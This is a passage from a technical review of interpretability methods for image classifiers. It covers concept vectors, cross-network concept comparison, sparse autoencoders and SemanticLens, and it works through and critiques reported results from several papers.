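The test shows that network 1 depends on some concepts that network 2 cannot reproduce, but these concepts may not explain why the two networks give different answers. Network 2 might recognise a barbell just as reliably from the weight plates. One could test whether the concepts explain the disagreements by checking whether the images on which the networks disagree are also those for which the regression predicts the concept badly.

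High similarity does not guarantee similar performance either. In another experiment, the researchers trained one ResNet-18 on all the bird species and another without 169 classes of waterbirds. They then retrained only the final layer of the second network on all the species. Its accuracy was 25%, compared with 34% for the first, but the two networks had only slightly more dissimilar concepts than two networks trained on all the species with different seeds. Losing a little information about each species may reduce accuracy without leaving any concept unmatched. Adding pictures of cars to the training set made the concepts considerably less similar.

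### Does relative depth determine which layers match?

Mikriukov and colleagues found that layers match best at the same relative depth, but their three detectors were all convolutional and were trained on the same task and images. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared layers across more varied pairs of networks. Relative depth was a good guide to which layers matched when the networks were of the same type but different sizes, such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

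Relative depth was a poor guide to which layers of ResNet-50 and ViT-S were similar. The first half of the layers examined in ResNet-50 were most similar to the first third of ViT-S. The mismatch was even larger between DINO and MAE, although both have twelve blocks. The first three blocks of DINO were similar to the first eight of MAE. Comparing only layers at the same relative depth could therefore make two networks seem to encode different concepts when they encode the same ones at different depths. For networks with different architectures or training methods, it is safer to compare every layer of one with every layer of the other.

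### One set of concepts for several networks

With many networks, comparing every pair takes a lot of computation. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) instead learned a single set of concepts for several networks at once. They used the last layers of three transformers: DINOv2, trained on unlabelled images; SigLIP, trained on images with captions; and a ViT classifier, trained on labelled images.

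The method builds on sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection. Here, each network has its own encoder and its own collection of vectors, but all of them share the list of concept strengths in between. In each training step, the method randomly chooses one network and encodes its activations as concept strengths. From these strengths, it reconstructs the activations of all three networks for the same images. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors:

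L = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − Zᵢ Dⱼ‖,

where Zᵢ contains the concept strengths computed from network i, Dⱼ contains the vectors of network j, and Aⱼ contains its actual activations. "Curves", for example, can be concept 17 in all three networks, with a different vector in each. There is no need to compare those vectors, because concept 17 has the same place in the shared list.

Thasarathan and colleagues report shared concepts ranging from colours and simple shapes to parts, objects and crowds of faces. Concepts that were active in all three networks tended to be more important for reconstructing the activations. Some of the shared concepts did not appear when the researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each network. DINOv2 also had features that the other two networks lacked.

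The training objective favours shared concepts. A concept that only DINOv2 encodes cannot help reconstruct DINOv2's activations from SigLIP's, so it may be missing from the shared list or poorly represented there. The number of shared concepts is therefore a biased estimate of how much the networks have in common. RSVC is better suited to finding differences because it extracts each network's concepts separately before comparing them.

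### Similar responses to different concepts

All these methods can give a high score to two different concepts that usually appear together. Suppose one network has a concept that responds only to hands and another has one that responds only to barbells. Of the 100 test pictures, 40 show both, 5 show only hands, 5 show only a barbell, and 50 show neither. If each concept is either fully present or absent, the correlation is 0.80, as high as the average between DINO and MAE. With 25 pictures of each kind, it would be 0.

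Patches and masks reduce this problem because they can separate a hand from the barbell it is holding. They do not help with concepts that occupy the same pixels, such as the shape and colour of a stop sign. Separating those concepts requires test images like the artificial traffic signs described earlier.

Even when two networks encode the same concept, that concept may be flawed. The three detectors all learned from MS COCO, so they could have learned the same accidental correlations. If all three associated pedestrians with pavements, their "pedestrian" concepts would match well, but all three might miss a person lying on a motorway.

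## Tests of whether a concept vector represents its concept

Concept alignment is the degree to which a concept vector captures the intended concept rather than something correlated with it. Researchers usually treat a concept model's accuracy on new images as evidence of alignment. *Probing the Probes* tests this practice by deliberately training vectors on the wrong images and checking whether their accuracy reveals the misalignment.

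### Concept vectors trained without the concept

The experiment uses a layer near the output of ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The researchers chose 148 objects from Broden, such as "horse", "car" and "building". For each object, they trained a logistic regression on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They tested the regression on 100 images of each kind, so guessing would be right half the time.

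They then trained a second vector for the same object, called a false-positive vector, without using any image of the object.

1. Run the first concept model on more images that do not contain the object.
2. Collect 50 images in which it wrongly detects the object. For "horse", some of these might show an empty pasture.
3. Train a new concept model to separate these 50 images from the original 50 without the object, as if the false positives did contain it.

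The ordinary vectors averaged 81% accuracy, and the false-positive vectors averaged 74%. Training without the object therefore removed only 7 of the 31 percentage points by which the ordinary vectors beat chance.

Suppose 85% of pictures with a horse show a pasture, and 15% of pictures without one do. A concept model that detects only pastures would be right 85% of the time, but it would miss every horse on a beach. Ordinary test images do not reveal this error because horses and pastures appear together as often in the test images as in the training images.

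The experiment shows that accuracy barely distinguishes a vector trained on a concept from one trained without it. It does not show that ordinary concept models get most of their accuracy from backgrounds, because the second model's training images were selected using the first, which had been trained on real horses. For "dog", the false positives included other animals, so the second vector may have learned fur and muzzles, which are part of what a dog looks like. The false positives could also include pictures in which annotators overlooked a dog.

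### What a high cosine can mean

The ordinary and false-positive vectors for the same object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. The most similar pair of different objects, "countertop" and "toilet", had a similarity of 0.535, and "sink" and "toilet" had 0.44. The researchers conclude that much of an ordinary vector's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, meaning features that help predict the concept but that it does not require.

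The comparison with "sink" and "toilet" may exaggerate this effect. According to the paper's algorithm, both vectors for an object are trained with the same 50 images that lack the object, and this alone makes the vectors more similar. Suppose P, F and N are the average activations of three equally large groups of random images. The vectors P − N and F − N don't represent anything, but their expected cosine is about 0.5 because they share the random variation in N. Logistic regression does not simply subtract averages, so the added similarity may be smaller here. A better baseline would be a vector that separates random images from the same 50 images.

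Shared settings may explain why "toilet" is so close to "sink" and "countertop", as with "headboard" and "bedroom" in *Net2Vec*. At the other extreme, "sky" has a cosine of −0.37 with "toilet" and −0.36 with "countertop". The sky usually belongs outdoors and the other two indoors, though the words are not opposites. Both the positive and the negative values could be explained if every vector partly encoded "indoors" or "outdoors".

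One possible remedy is to remove the part of the ordinary vector v that points along the false-positive vector f. If both have length 1, the result is

v − (v · f) f.

At a cosine of 0.62, this step removes 0.62², or 38%, of the vector's squared length. The researchers generated images that strongly activate the "car" vector before and after the step, and found much less road and vegetation in the second set. But the same step could remove fur from the vector for "dog".

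### Three kinds of alignment measure

*Probing the Probes* proposes three kinds of measure that are more specific to the concept than ordinary accuracy.

**Hard accuracy** is a concept model's accuracy on test images after the researchers replace the backgrounds with random images that do not contain the concept. A model that relies on pastures to detect horses should do badly on this test.

**The segmentation score** measures how much of the evidence for a concept comes from the pixels that show it. A linear concept model's output is the sum of the contributions from each map position, if the constant is spread evenly over the map. The score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the correct mask. If four positions contribute 3, 1, −2 and 2, and the mask covers only the first, the score is 3 / (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.5.

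**Augmentation robustness** measures whether the concept model's response stays the same after a change that should not matter, such as flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If Δz is the resulting change in activation and v has length 1, the robustness is

R = 1 − mean of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖.

It is 1 if the change is always at right angles to the concept vector, and 0 if the change is always along it.

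The researchers compared five types of vector. Ordinary vectors come from logistic regression on whole-image labels, and segmentation vectors come from predicting masks, as in *Net2Vec*. A mixed vector is the average of these two, while a joint vector comes from training on both tasks at once. A pattern vector is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. They also trained a translation-invariant version of each, with one weight per filter instead of a separate weight for each filter at each map position.

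| Vector | Accuracy (%) | Hard accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9 | 55.1 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Pattern | 80.4 | 53.5 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 63.3 | 59.0 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 83.1 | 57.1 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Joint | 81.5 | 54.4 | 0.147 | 0.961 |
| Ordinary, translation-invariant | 84.8 | 57.1 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Pattern, translation-invariant | 82.3 | 53.9 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
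| Segmentation, translation-invariant | 72.8 | 60.7 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed, translation-invariant | 84.8 | 58.6 | 0.205 | 0.968 |
| Joint, translation-invariant | 82.1 | 54.7 | 0.152 | 0.956 |

(The table averages five repetitions of a separate experiment, so the ordinary vectors have 82.9% here rather than 81%.)

The clearest result is the hard accuracy of the ordinary vectors, which falls from 82.9% to 55.1% with new backgrounds, about five points above guessing. As with the artificial traffic signs, part of this drop may come from the unusual look of the edited images. Pasting the same objects onto new but typical backgrounds, such as horses onto other pastures, would show how much the editing contributes.

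The other two measures need a baseline. If contributions were spread evenly over the image, the segmentation score would equal the share of the image that the object fills, which the paper does not report. A score of 0.161 could therefore be good if the objects are small but poor if they are large.

Robustness is even harder to interpret because a vector that represents nothing would score very high. At the usual input size, the layer has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 outputs, and a random direction in a space that large would have a robustness of about 0.997. This is higher than any value in the last column, so robustness is useful only alongside evidence that the vector detects the concept.

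### How far better training helps

The results in the table partly support the idea that the fault lies in the training method rather than in concept vectors themselves. Segmentation masks mark the part of the image that matters, and translation invariance prevents the concept model from relying on features at fixed positions. Translation invariance alone raises the hard accuracy of ordinary vectors from 55.1% to 57.1%, segmentation alone raises it to 59.0%, and both together raise it to 60.7%. Using both doubles the margin over chance, but the best vectors still misclassify about four in ten images with new backgrounds.

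Segmentation also lowers accuracy on unedited images, to 72.8% even with translation invariance. Translation-invariant mixed vectors are a better compromise, with 84.8% on unedited images and 58.6% on new backgrounds. More training images also improved the ordinary and segmentation vectors on both kinds of test image.

Maps of the individual contributions help explain these results. The ordinary vector for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky, and this was less common with translation invariance. The segmentation vector for "car" relied less on roads but seemed to respond to shiny metal, which other objects also have. The researchers conclude that none of their vectors was fully aligned, and that full alignment may be impossible if a layer does not encode the concept linearly.

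The vectors did, however, capture something about their concepts. In a TCAV test, moving activations along the "dog" vector raised the predicted probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time. For most other classes, the figure was close to the 50% expected from an irrelevant concept. All the vector types showed this difference.

### Pattern vectors and noise

Even without spurious correlations, a vector that separates images well can point in the wrong direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) traces this problem to how linear classifiers cancel noise.

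Suppose filter 1 responds to both stripes and brightness, while filter 2 responds only to brightness. Three plain pictures of increasing brightness give the activations (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Adding stripes raises filter 1 by one, giving (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). The true direction for "striped" is therefore (1, 0), but projecting onto it gives 0, 1 and 2 for the plain pictures and 1, 2 and 3 for the striped ones, so the groups overlap. The dot product with (1, −1) is 0 for every plain picture and 1 for every striped one, because subtracting filter 2 cancels the effect of brightness. A classifier trained to separate the groups will therefore learn (1, −1) rather than the true direction.

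But moving an activation along (1, −1) also makes the picture darker. If a class score depends only on filter 2, its gradient is (0, 1) and stripes have no effect on the score. The vector (1, −1) still gives a sensitivity of −1 for every image, so TCAV would suggest that stripes always count against the class.

Pahde and colleagues avoid this with Pattern-CAVs, the pattern vectors in the table above. In the example, the averages are (2, 1) with stripes and (1, 1) without, so their difference is (1, 0). Given enough images, noise unrelated to the concept affects both averages equally and cancels out in the difference.

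Pattern vectors also handle differences in scale correctly. If filter 1 produced values ten times larger, adding stripes would change the activation by (10, 0). A classifier's weight for that filter would shrink to a tenth of its old value, making the weight vector (0.1, −1), which has a cosine of 0.10 with the true direction. Rescaling the filters before training reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues say researchers often omit this step.

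One test of pattern vectors added known concepts to images, such as a timestamp on pictures of skin lesions and extra brightness in X-rays of hands. A third data set contained artificial birds whose species depended on a single body part. The true direction for each image was the change in activation when the concept was added. In all three data sets and all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, pattern vectors had a higher cosine with this direction than vectors from a support vector machine, although the support vector machine separated the images better. The test somewhat favours pattern vectors, because the average of the true directions over many images is, like a pattern vector, a difference of means.

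Pattern vectors also helped reduce networks' reliance on the timestamp. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's vector. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the evidence for a prediction fell from 62% to 26% with a pattern vector, and to 54% with the best classifier vector. In EfficientNet-B0, the pattern vector reduced this share only from 55% to 52%. In ResNet18, it raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 54% to 73%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%.

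These results seem to conflict with *Probing the Probes*, in which pattern vectors have the lowest hard accuracy. The results probably differ because averaging removes noise unrelated to the concept but keeps features that accompany it. Suppose the data contain only the two darker plain pictures and the two brighter striped ones. The difference of means is then (2.5, 1.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (2, 1), which includes brightness, while (1, −1) still separates the groups perfectly. Few features naturally occur with an artificial timestamp, but roads usually appear with cars. *Probing the Probes* also found that pattern vectors did not become more accurate with more training images, because a few cars without roads hardly change an average.

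### Stability under retraining

A vector is hard to trust if training it again gives a different one. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, measure this with

stability = separability × consistency.

Consistency is the mean cosine similarity between vectors for the same concept from 15 training runs. Separability is the model's average F1 score at distinguishing the concept from the other concepts in the test. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of examples found. Stability is the product of consistency and separability, which is low if either is low, so a vector that is the same in every run but detects nothing does not count as stable.

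They examined three object detectors with the concepts "legs", "head" and "torso", and three classifiers with "stripes", "zigzags" and "dots". They also compared vectors with one weight per filter, one per map position, and one for every filter at every position. The table gives their results for the earliest layer they tested in the detector YOLOv5.

| Weights | Consistency | Separability | Stability |
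|---|---|---|---|
| One per filter | 0.977 | 0.749 | 0.732 |
| One per position | 0.522 | 0.427 | 0.223 |
| One per filter and position | 0.346 | 0.576 | 0.199 |

Vectors with one weight per filter were the most stable overall. In the best layer of each of the six networks, their stability scores were between 0.876 and 0.915. Averaging over positions greatly reduces the number of weights to learn, and the model no longer has to learn separately what a head looks like in each part of the image. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend using at least 40 to 60 training images per concept, because adding more usually improved stability only slightly.

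The consistency values may overstate how consistent the vectors are. Each run trained on 80 of 100 images. If all the runs drew on the same 100, any two shared at least 60 training images, so vectors trained on completely new images might differ more.

Stability does not imply alignment either, since repeated training can produce the same mixture of car and road each time. The synthetic images in the detector tests, which show body parts on random noise, reduce this risk, but ordinary photographs do not.

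Mikriukov and colleagues also checked whether small changes to an image affect the sensitivities in TCAV. They averaged the gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image and compared the result with the usual gradient. The sign of the sensitivity stayed the same in at least 90% of cases in every layer they tested. The size changed by up to 31% in early layers but by less than 1% in the last layer of ResNet50. The TCAV score counts only signs, so it should be less affected than measures that use the size.

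### Does a concept keep its meaning between layers?

Retraining compares vectors in one layer, but an engineer also has to choose which layer to examine. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call two vectors consistent across layers if adding one in the earlier layer has the same effect as adding the other in the later layer:

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are an image's activations in the two layers, v₁ and v₂ are the concept vectors, and f is the computation between the layers. The equation has to hold for every image. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a smooth f, this is possible only if f is linear apart from a part that repeats exactly with each step along v₁. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition.

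Nicolson and colleagues then measured the distance between the two sides of the equation for "striped" in ResNet-50. Concept vectors matched better than random ones, but even vectors optimised to match left some error. They suggest that different layers encode different aspects of a concept.

As a result, TCAV scores can depend on the choice of layer. Concept models for "striped" had an accuracy above 96% in every layer tested. In a late layer, stripes seemed to make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while earlier layers showed no such effect. To measure how common these disagreements are, Nicolson and colleagues calculate

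consistency score = |2 × (p − 0.5)|,

where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the average for random vectors. If three of four layers are above it, the consistency score is 0.5. If two are above and two below, it is 0.

The mean score was 0.868 for 16 concepts and six classes in ResNet-50, and 0.841 for a network trained on Elements, a dataset of artificial images. If the direction of the effect were random in each of four layers, the mean would be 0.375. The effect therefore had the same direction in most layers, but 14% of the scores in ResNet-50 and 23% in the Elements network were 0.5 or lower. Testing only one layer would not reveal these cases.

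### Entanglement

A concept vector is entangled with a second concept if it also distinguishes images with that second concept from images without it. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements because they could control which concepts appear together. Each image contains several small shapes with different colours and textures. They trained networks on three versions of the data:

- In one version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely.
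- In another, triangles could have any colour, but no other shape could be red.
- In the last, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle.

The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and slight positive similarity in the second. In the last version, they were almost as similar to each other as repeated vectors for the same concept. No method could be expected to separate the two concepts in that version, just as none could separate octagonal signs from the word "STOP" using ordinary photographs.

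The cosine between vectors for concepts that exclude each other, such as "red" and "blue", was often negative. The vector for "red" therefore also encodes "not blue" and "not green". The test for body parts described earlier would have counted a negative cosine as an error, but whether it is an error depends on whether the two concepts can occur in the same place.

Entanglement also affected TCAV. Colour should not matter for the class "striped triangles", but "red" had a high TCAV score for this class in the version where only triangles could be red. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely that the network used colour. They attribute the high score to the similarity between the vectors for "red" and "triangle".

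Their argument is not conclusive. In this version, every red shape is a triangle, so red is reliable evidence for the class even though triangles can be other colors. A network could use that evidence and still classify every one of these images correctly. One could test this with red striped squares, which never occurred in training. If they raised the score for "striped triangles" more than blue striped squares did, the high TCAV score for "red" would be at least partly correct.

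### Where in the image the concept appears

Concept vectors with a separate weight for each position can also depend on where the concept appears in the training examples. To visualize this, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the weights in the shape of the activation map and calculate the spatial norm, which is the length of the weight vector at each position. If a position has the weights 3 and 4 for two filters, its spatial norm is 5. Positions with a norm near zero have almost no influence on the TCAV score.

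When the training examples showed stripes only on the left, the norms were high on the left and close to zero on the right. When stripes appeared in all parts of the image, the norms were even on average, although individual vectors could still have higher norms on one side.

This dependence is a fault if the vector is meant to represent "striped" anywhere in the image, but it can be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left". The vector for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. This confirmed that the network treated stripes on the two sides differently, which a vector with one weight per filter could not have shown.

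### Applying the tests to a skin-cancer network

Nicolson and colleagues also applied these tests to a ResNet50 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. They trained vectors for medical concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, and for features that should not affect the diagnosis, such as a ruler in the picture.

The concept models for the medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate with random images as negatives. Their accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the negatives were images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature. The TCAV scores also looked reasonable, because many were consistent across layers and irregular features made a diagnosis of melanoma more likely.

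With the labelled negatives, the vector for "regular blood vessels" was more similar to the one for "irregular blood vessels" than to any other, with a cosine similarity of 0.11. All its other similarities were zero or negative. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues had expected opposite concepts to be less similar than others, so they suspect that the shared negative images caused the similarity. They conclude that neither set of medical vectors gives meaningful TCAV scores.

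The similarity may arise simply because both concept models detect vessels of any kind. They can succeed this way because the positive images for both concepts show visible vessels and the negative images show none. Training a model to separate irregular from regular vessels would remove this shortcut, because both groups of images would then contain vessels.

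## Measures for features found without labels

The tests on the skin-cancer network started from a list of medical concepts and known distractions, such as rulers. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* points out that such tests don't examine the rest of the network, which may contain other spurious features.

Large vision models make the problem worse. CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, has to represent far more than the 1,197 concepts in Broden, and nobody has labelled examples of them all. Examining neurons one by one doesn't solve the problem either, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as mobile phones and rulers. Researchers have therefore begun to extract thousands of features automatically. These features have no names, so measures for them can't depend on labels.

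### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis: as *Net2Vec* argued for filters, a network combines neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It has an encoder, which turns an activation v into a list of feature strengths φ(v), and a decoder, which turns the list back into an activation v̂:

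φ(v) = ReLU(W₁(v − b)), v̂ = W₂φ(v) + b.

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖φ(v)‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. Each feature has its own vector in W₂, which serves as an unnamed concept vector. Together, these vectors form the dictionary.

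Suppose a layer has two neurons but encodes three concepts, with the vectors (1, 0) for "parrot", (−0.5, 0.87) for "pencil" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "ruler". The first neuron alone can't distinguish a pencil from a ruler, because both vectors have −0.5 as their first entry. A picture with a prominent pencil might have the activation (−1, 1.73). If the encoder uses the same three vectors as weights and b is zero, the weighted sums are −1, 2 and −1. The ReLU sets the two negative sums to zero, and multiplying the "pencil" vector by the remaining 2 restores the activation.

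The method works less well when several concepts appear at once. A parrot and a pencil, each with strength 1, give the activation (0.5, 0.87), and the same encoder assigns each a strength of only 0.5. The method therefore assumes that few concepts are present in any one image.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs. They kept only the strongest features for each image, usually about 20, instead of penalising feature strengths. The dictionaries had 1 to 64 times as many features as the layer had outputs.

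With 20 features per image, one of these autoencoders reproduced 66.8% of the variation in CLIP's last layer. The figure was 31.3% with one feature per image and 74.9% with 50. A concept in the variation that isn't reproduced may have no feature, so someone could inspect the whole dictionary and still miss it.

### Describing a unit with a second network

SemanticLens, from the research institute Fraunhofer HHI, automatically describes units in a network. A unit can be a neuron, a filter or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, although the published experiments use neurons and filters. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues released the work in January 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it that August.

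The method has three steps.

1. Find the images that activate the unit most strongly, usually 30, and crop each to the region that caused the activation.
2. Pass the crops through a second, general-purpose network such as CLIP, and average the resulting vectors. The average is the unit's position in the second network's space.
3. Calculate how much the unit contributes to each prediction, by passing the output score backwards through the layers and dividing it among the units.

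CLIP places texts and images in the same space, so a user can search for units by typing a word. A unit's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the word's vector, minus the cosine similarity between its vector and the vector for an empty text.

Dreyer and colleagues used this to examine how an ImageNet classifier recognises oxen. Some units that mattered for this class matched none of the expected phrases. Their example images showed palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, which tend to appear with oxen in the training photographs. The researchers then generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them. This test is convincing because it checks the network's behaviour directly, without relying on the labels that CLIP assigned.

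### Clarity, polysemanticity, similarity and redundancy

SemanticLens derives four measures from the second network's vectors.

**Clarity** is the mean cosine similarity between all pairs of a unit's example images. Suppose a unit has four examples, two nearly identical flamingos and two nearly identical sunsets. Two of the six pairs have a cosine of about 1. If the other four, which each match a flamingo with a sunset, have a cosine of 0, the clarity is about 0.33.

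**Polysemanticity** measures whether low clarity comes from separate meanings. A clustering method divides the examples into two groups, and the score is 1 minus the cosine between the groups' average vectors. The flamingo and sunset unit scores 1. Suppose another unit has four examples with a cosine of 0.33 between every pair. Its clarity is also 0.33, but if each group has two examples, the group averages have a cosine of 0.5, so its polysemanticity is 0.5.

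The polysemanticity score does not depend on the number of images in each group. If 19 of 20 images are nearly identical and one is unrelated, clarity is 0.9, but polysemanticity is 1 if the clustering puts the unrelated image in its own group. The group sizes are therefore worth checking before concluding that a unit has two meanings.

**Similarity** is the cosine between the positions of two units. Unlike the cosine between concept vectors, it also works for units from different layers or networks, because the second network maps them all into the same space.

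**Redundancy** is the average, over all units, of each unit's similarity to its closest neighbour. If two units for stripes have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and a unit for wheels has a similarity of 0.2 to both, redundancy is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.67. But two units with similar examples are not necessarily interchangeable. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and a striped boarfish mean much the same to a person, but a network may need separate units for them to tell the animals apart.

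The researchers also trained four networks on part of ImageNet, with and without a penalty that keeps most activations low. The table gives the average scores in percent, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.0 → 60.2 | 91.5 → 67.0 | 84.4 → 44.8 |
| ResNet50 | 47.7 → 56.4 | 89.3 → 87.7 | 89.1 → 70.7 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 → 52.1 | 83.3 → 83.2 | 81.6 → 52.9 |
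| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.6 → 48.0 | 84.8 → 71.8 | 79.1 → 82.8 |

Clarity rose in every network. The effect on polysemanticity was uneven, and redundancy increased in one of the four.

### Comparison with human judgement

Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 participants online to test whether the measures match what people see. In the similarity test, participants picked the odd one out of three groups of images, two from the same unit and one from another. They were correct in 85.6% of cases, compared with over 97% when the choice was based on the second network's vectors. In other tests, participants rated how easy it was to see a common theme, or counted the themes in a set of images. The correlations between the computed measures and people's answers were above 0.74.

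The researchers first discarded many of the answers, keeping 59 of 108 sets for similarity. They dropped sets with low accuracy and sets in which participants did not become less confident as the groups became more similar. Removing careless answers is reasonable, but the second criterion also favours participants who behaved as the researchers expected, so the correlations may be somewhat too high.

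### A skin-cancer classifier and the ABCDE rule

Dermatologists look for melanoma using the ABCDE rule, which stands for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. Dreyer and colleagues checked whether a VGG16 network had units for these criteria. The network had learned to separate melanoma from other skin lesions in the public ISIC 2019 collection. The second network was a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.

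They wrote about 70 phrases for the five criteria, such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and others for harmless lesions and other diseases. About two dozen more described things that should not affect the diagnosis, such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They then compared these phrases with the 512 units in the network's last feature layer.

Some units matched "blue-white veil" and "irregular streaks", which a doctor would want the network to use. Others matched "red skin", "blue coloured band-aid" and "measurement scale bar". The network relied strongly on red skin and band-aids when it decided against melanoma, and scale bars counted slightly more towards melanoma than against it. None of the test images with band-aids or red skin showed a melanoma, so test accuracy could not have exposed the network's reliance on those two features.

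The researchers tried two repairs. They removed 40 of the 512 units and, separately, retrained the network on images with rulers, plasters and red tints added at random. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images, with accuracy for melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. But after they removed the units, tinting an image red still lowered accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the added features.

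The units labelled "red skin" were therefore only part of what responds to red in the network. The direction of the error is also unexpected, because if red skin counts against melanoma, a red tint should have made the network more accurate on the other lesions. A tint colours the lesion as well as the skin around it, so it may have acted through units that respond to the lesion's colour.

The comparison with the ABCDE rule also has limits. A single photograph cannot show how a lesion has evolved, so the phrases for this criterion include stand-ins such as "crusty surface". A cropped picture without a scale does not show a lesion's actual size, so a match with "larger than 6mm" is unlikely to be based on it. There were far more medical phrases than phrases for distractions, so a unit that matches no phrase well is more likely to get a medical label by chance. Even a correct label for every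 criterion would not show that the network combines the criteria as a dermatologist does.

### The monosemanticity score

Clarity considers only the images that activate a unit most strongly. Pach and colleagues propose a monosemanticity score that takes in a whole collection of images and weights each by its activation. They first rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The score is then

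MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ,

where aₙ and aₘ are the rescaled activations for two different images, sₙₘ is the cosine between the images' vectors in a second network, and both sums run over all pairs. The second network is DINOv2. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. That would put any unit that responds to few images close to zero, so the reported scores of up to 1.00 presumably come from the weighted average that the text describes.)

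Suppose four images have rescaled activations of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The first two have a cosine of 0.9, and the third has a cosine of 0.1 with the first and 0.2 with the second. The three pairs among these images have weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.16, and any pair with the fourth image has a weight of zero. The score is (0.72 + 0.02 + 0.03) / 1.16 = 0.67.

In a user study, 71 people saw the 16 most activating images for each of two units and chose the more focused set. Their majority choice agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was 55.7%, barely above chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score is therefore useful for finding large differences but not for ranking units that score about the same.

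The best neuron in each of five CLIP layers scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder features scored at least 0.57, even when the dictionary had no more features than the layer had outputs. Pach and colleagues conclude from this that sparsity itself separates concepts.

The rescaling probably exaggerates this contrast, because neurons in a transformer can have negative activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for the 1% of images that show parrots, −5 for one other image and 0 for the rest. After rescaling, the parrot images have a value of 1 and nearly all the others have 0.5. Pairs of parrot images then make up only about 0.04% of the total weight, so the score is close to the average similarity of random images, even though the neuron detects parrots perfectly. Autoencoder features avoid this problem because they are exactly zero for most images. Setting negative activations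 to zero before rescaling would make the comparison fairer.

The best score is also a poor guide to the rest of the dictionary. In the widest dictionaries, it reached 1.00 in every layer, but a feature that responds only to two copies of the same photograph would also score 1.00. Across all features in the last layer, scores rose until the dictionary was four times as wide as the layer, then fell, ending lower than in a dictionary the same width as the layer.

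A focused feature may still have no effect on the output. Pach and colleagues tested for one by inserting an autoencoder into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They showed the model a white picture, set one feature at a time to a high value and asked for a one-word description. The average similarity between the answer and the feature's top images was 0.259, compared with 0.212 without the change. Random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairs scored 0.283, so the increase was about half the gap between random and correct pairs.

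### Agreement between training runs

Training an autoencoder again can produce a different dictionary. With labelled concepts, one can compare the two vectors for "stripes", but here nothing indicates which features correspond. The two dictionaries first have to be matched, for example by choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine:

stability = max (1/c) Σ cos(vᵢ, v′ₚ₍ᵢ₎),

where c is the number of features, p is a pairing that assigns each vector v of the first dictionary a vector v′ of the second, and the maximum is over all pairings. If the best pairing of two small dictionaries has cosines of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, the stability is 0.70. The average hides that two features reappeared and one did not, so it helps to report the cosine for each feature as well.

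Fel, Lubana and colleagues developed Archetypal SAEs in 2025 to make dictionaries more stable. In these autoencoders, each dictionary vector must stay close to a weighted average of real activations, which limits the directions training can choose. This constraint can also raise the cosines between unrelated features, because averages of real activations all contain whatever the activations have in common. The stability of a constrained dictionary is therefore easier to interpret alongside the average cosine between its unmatched features.

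### Similar concepts and similar images

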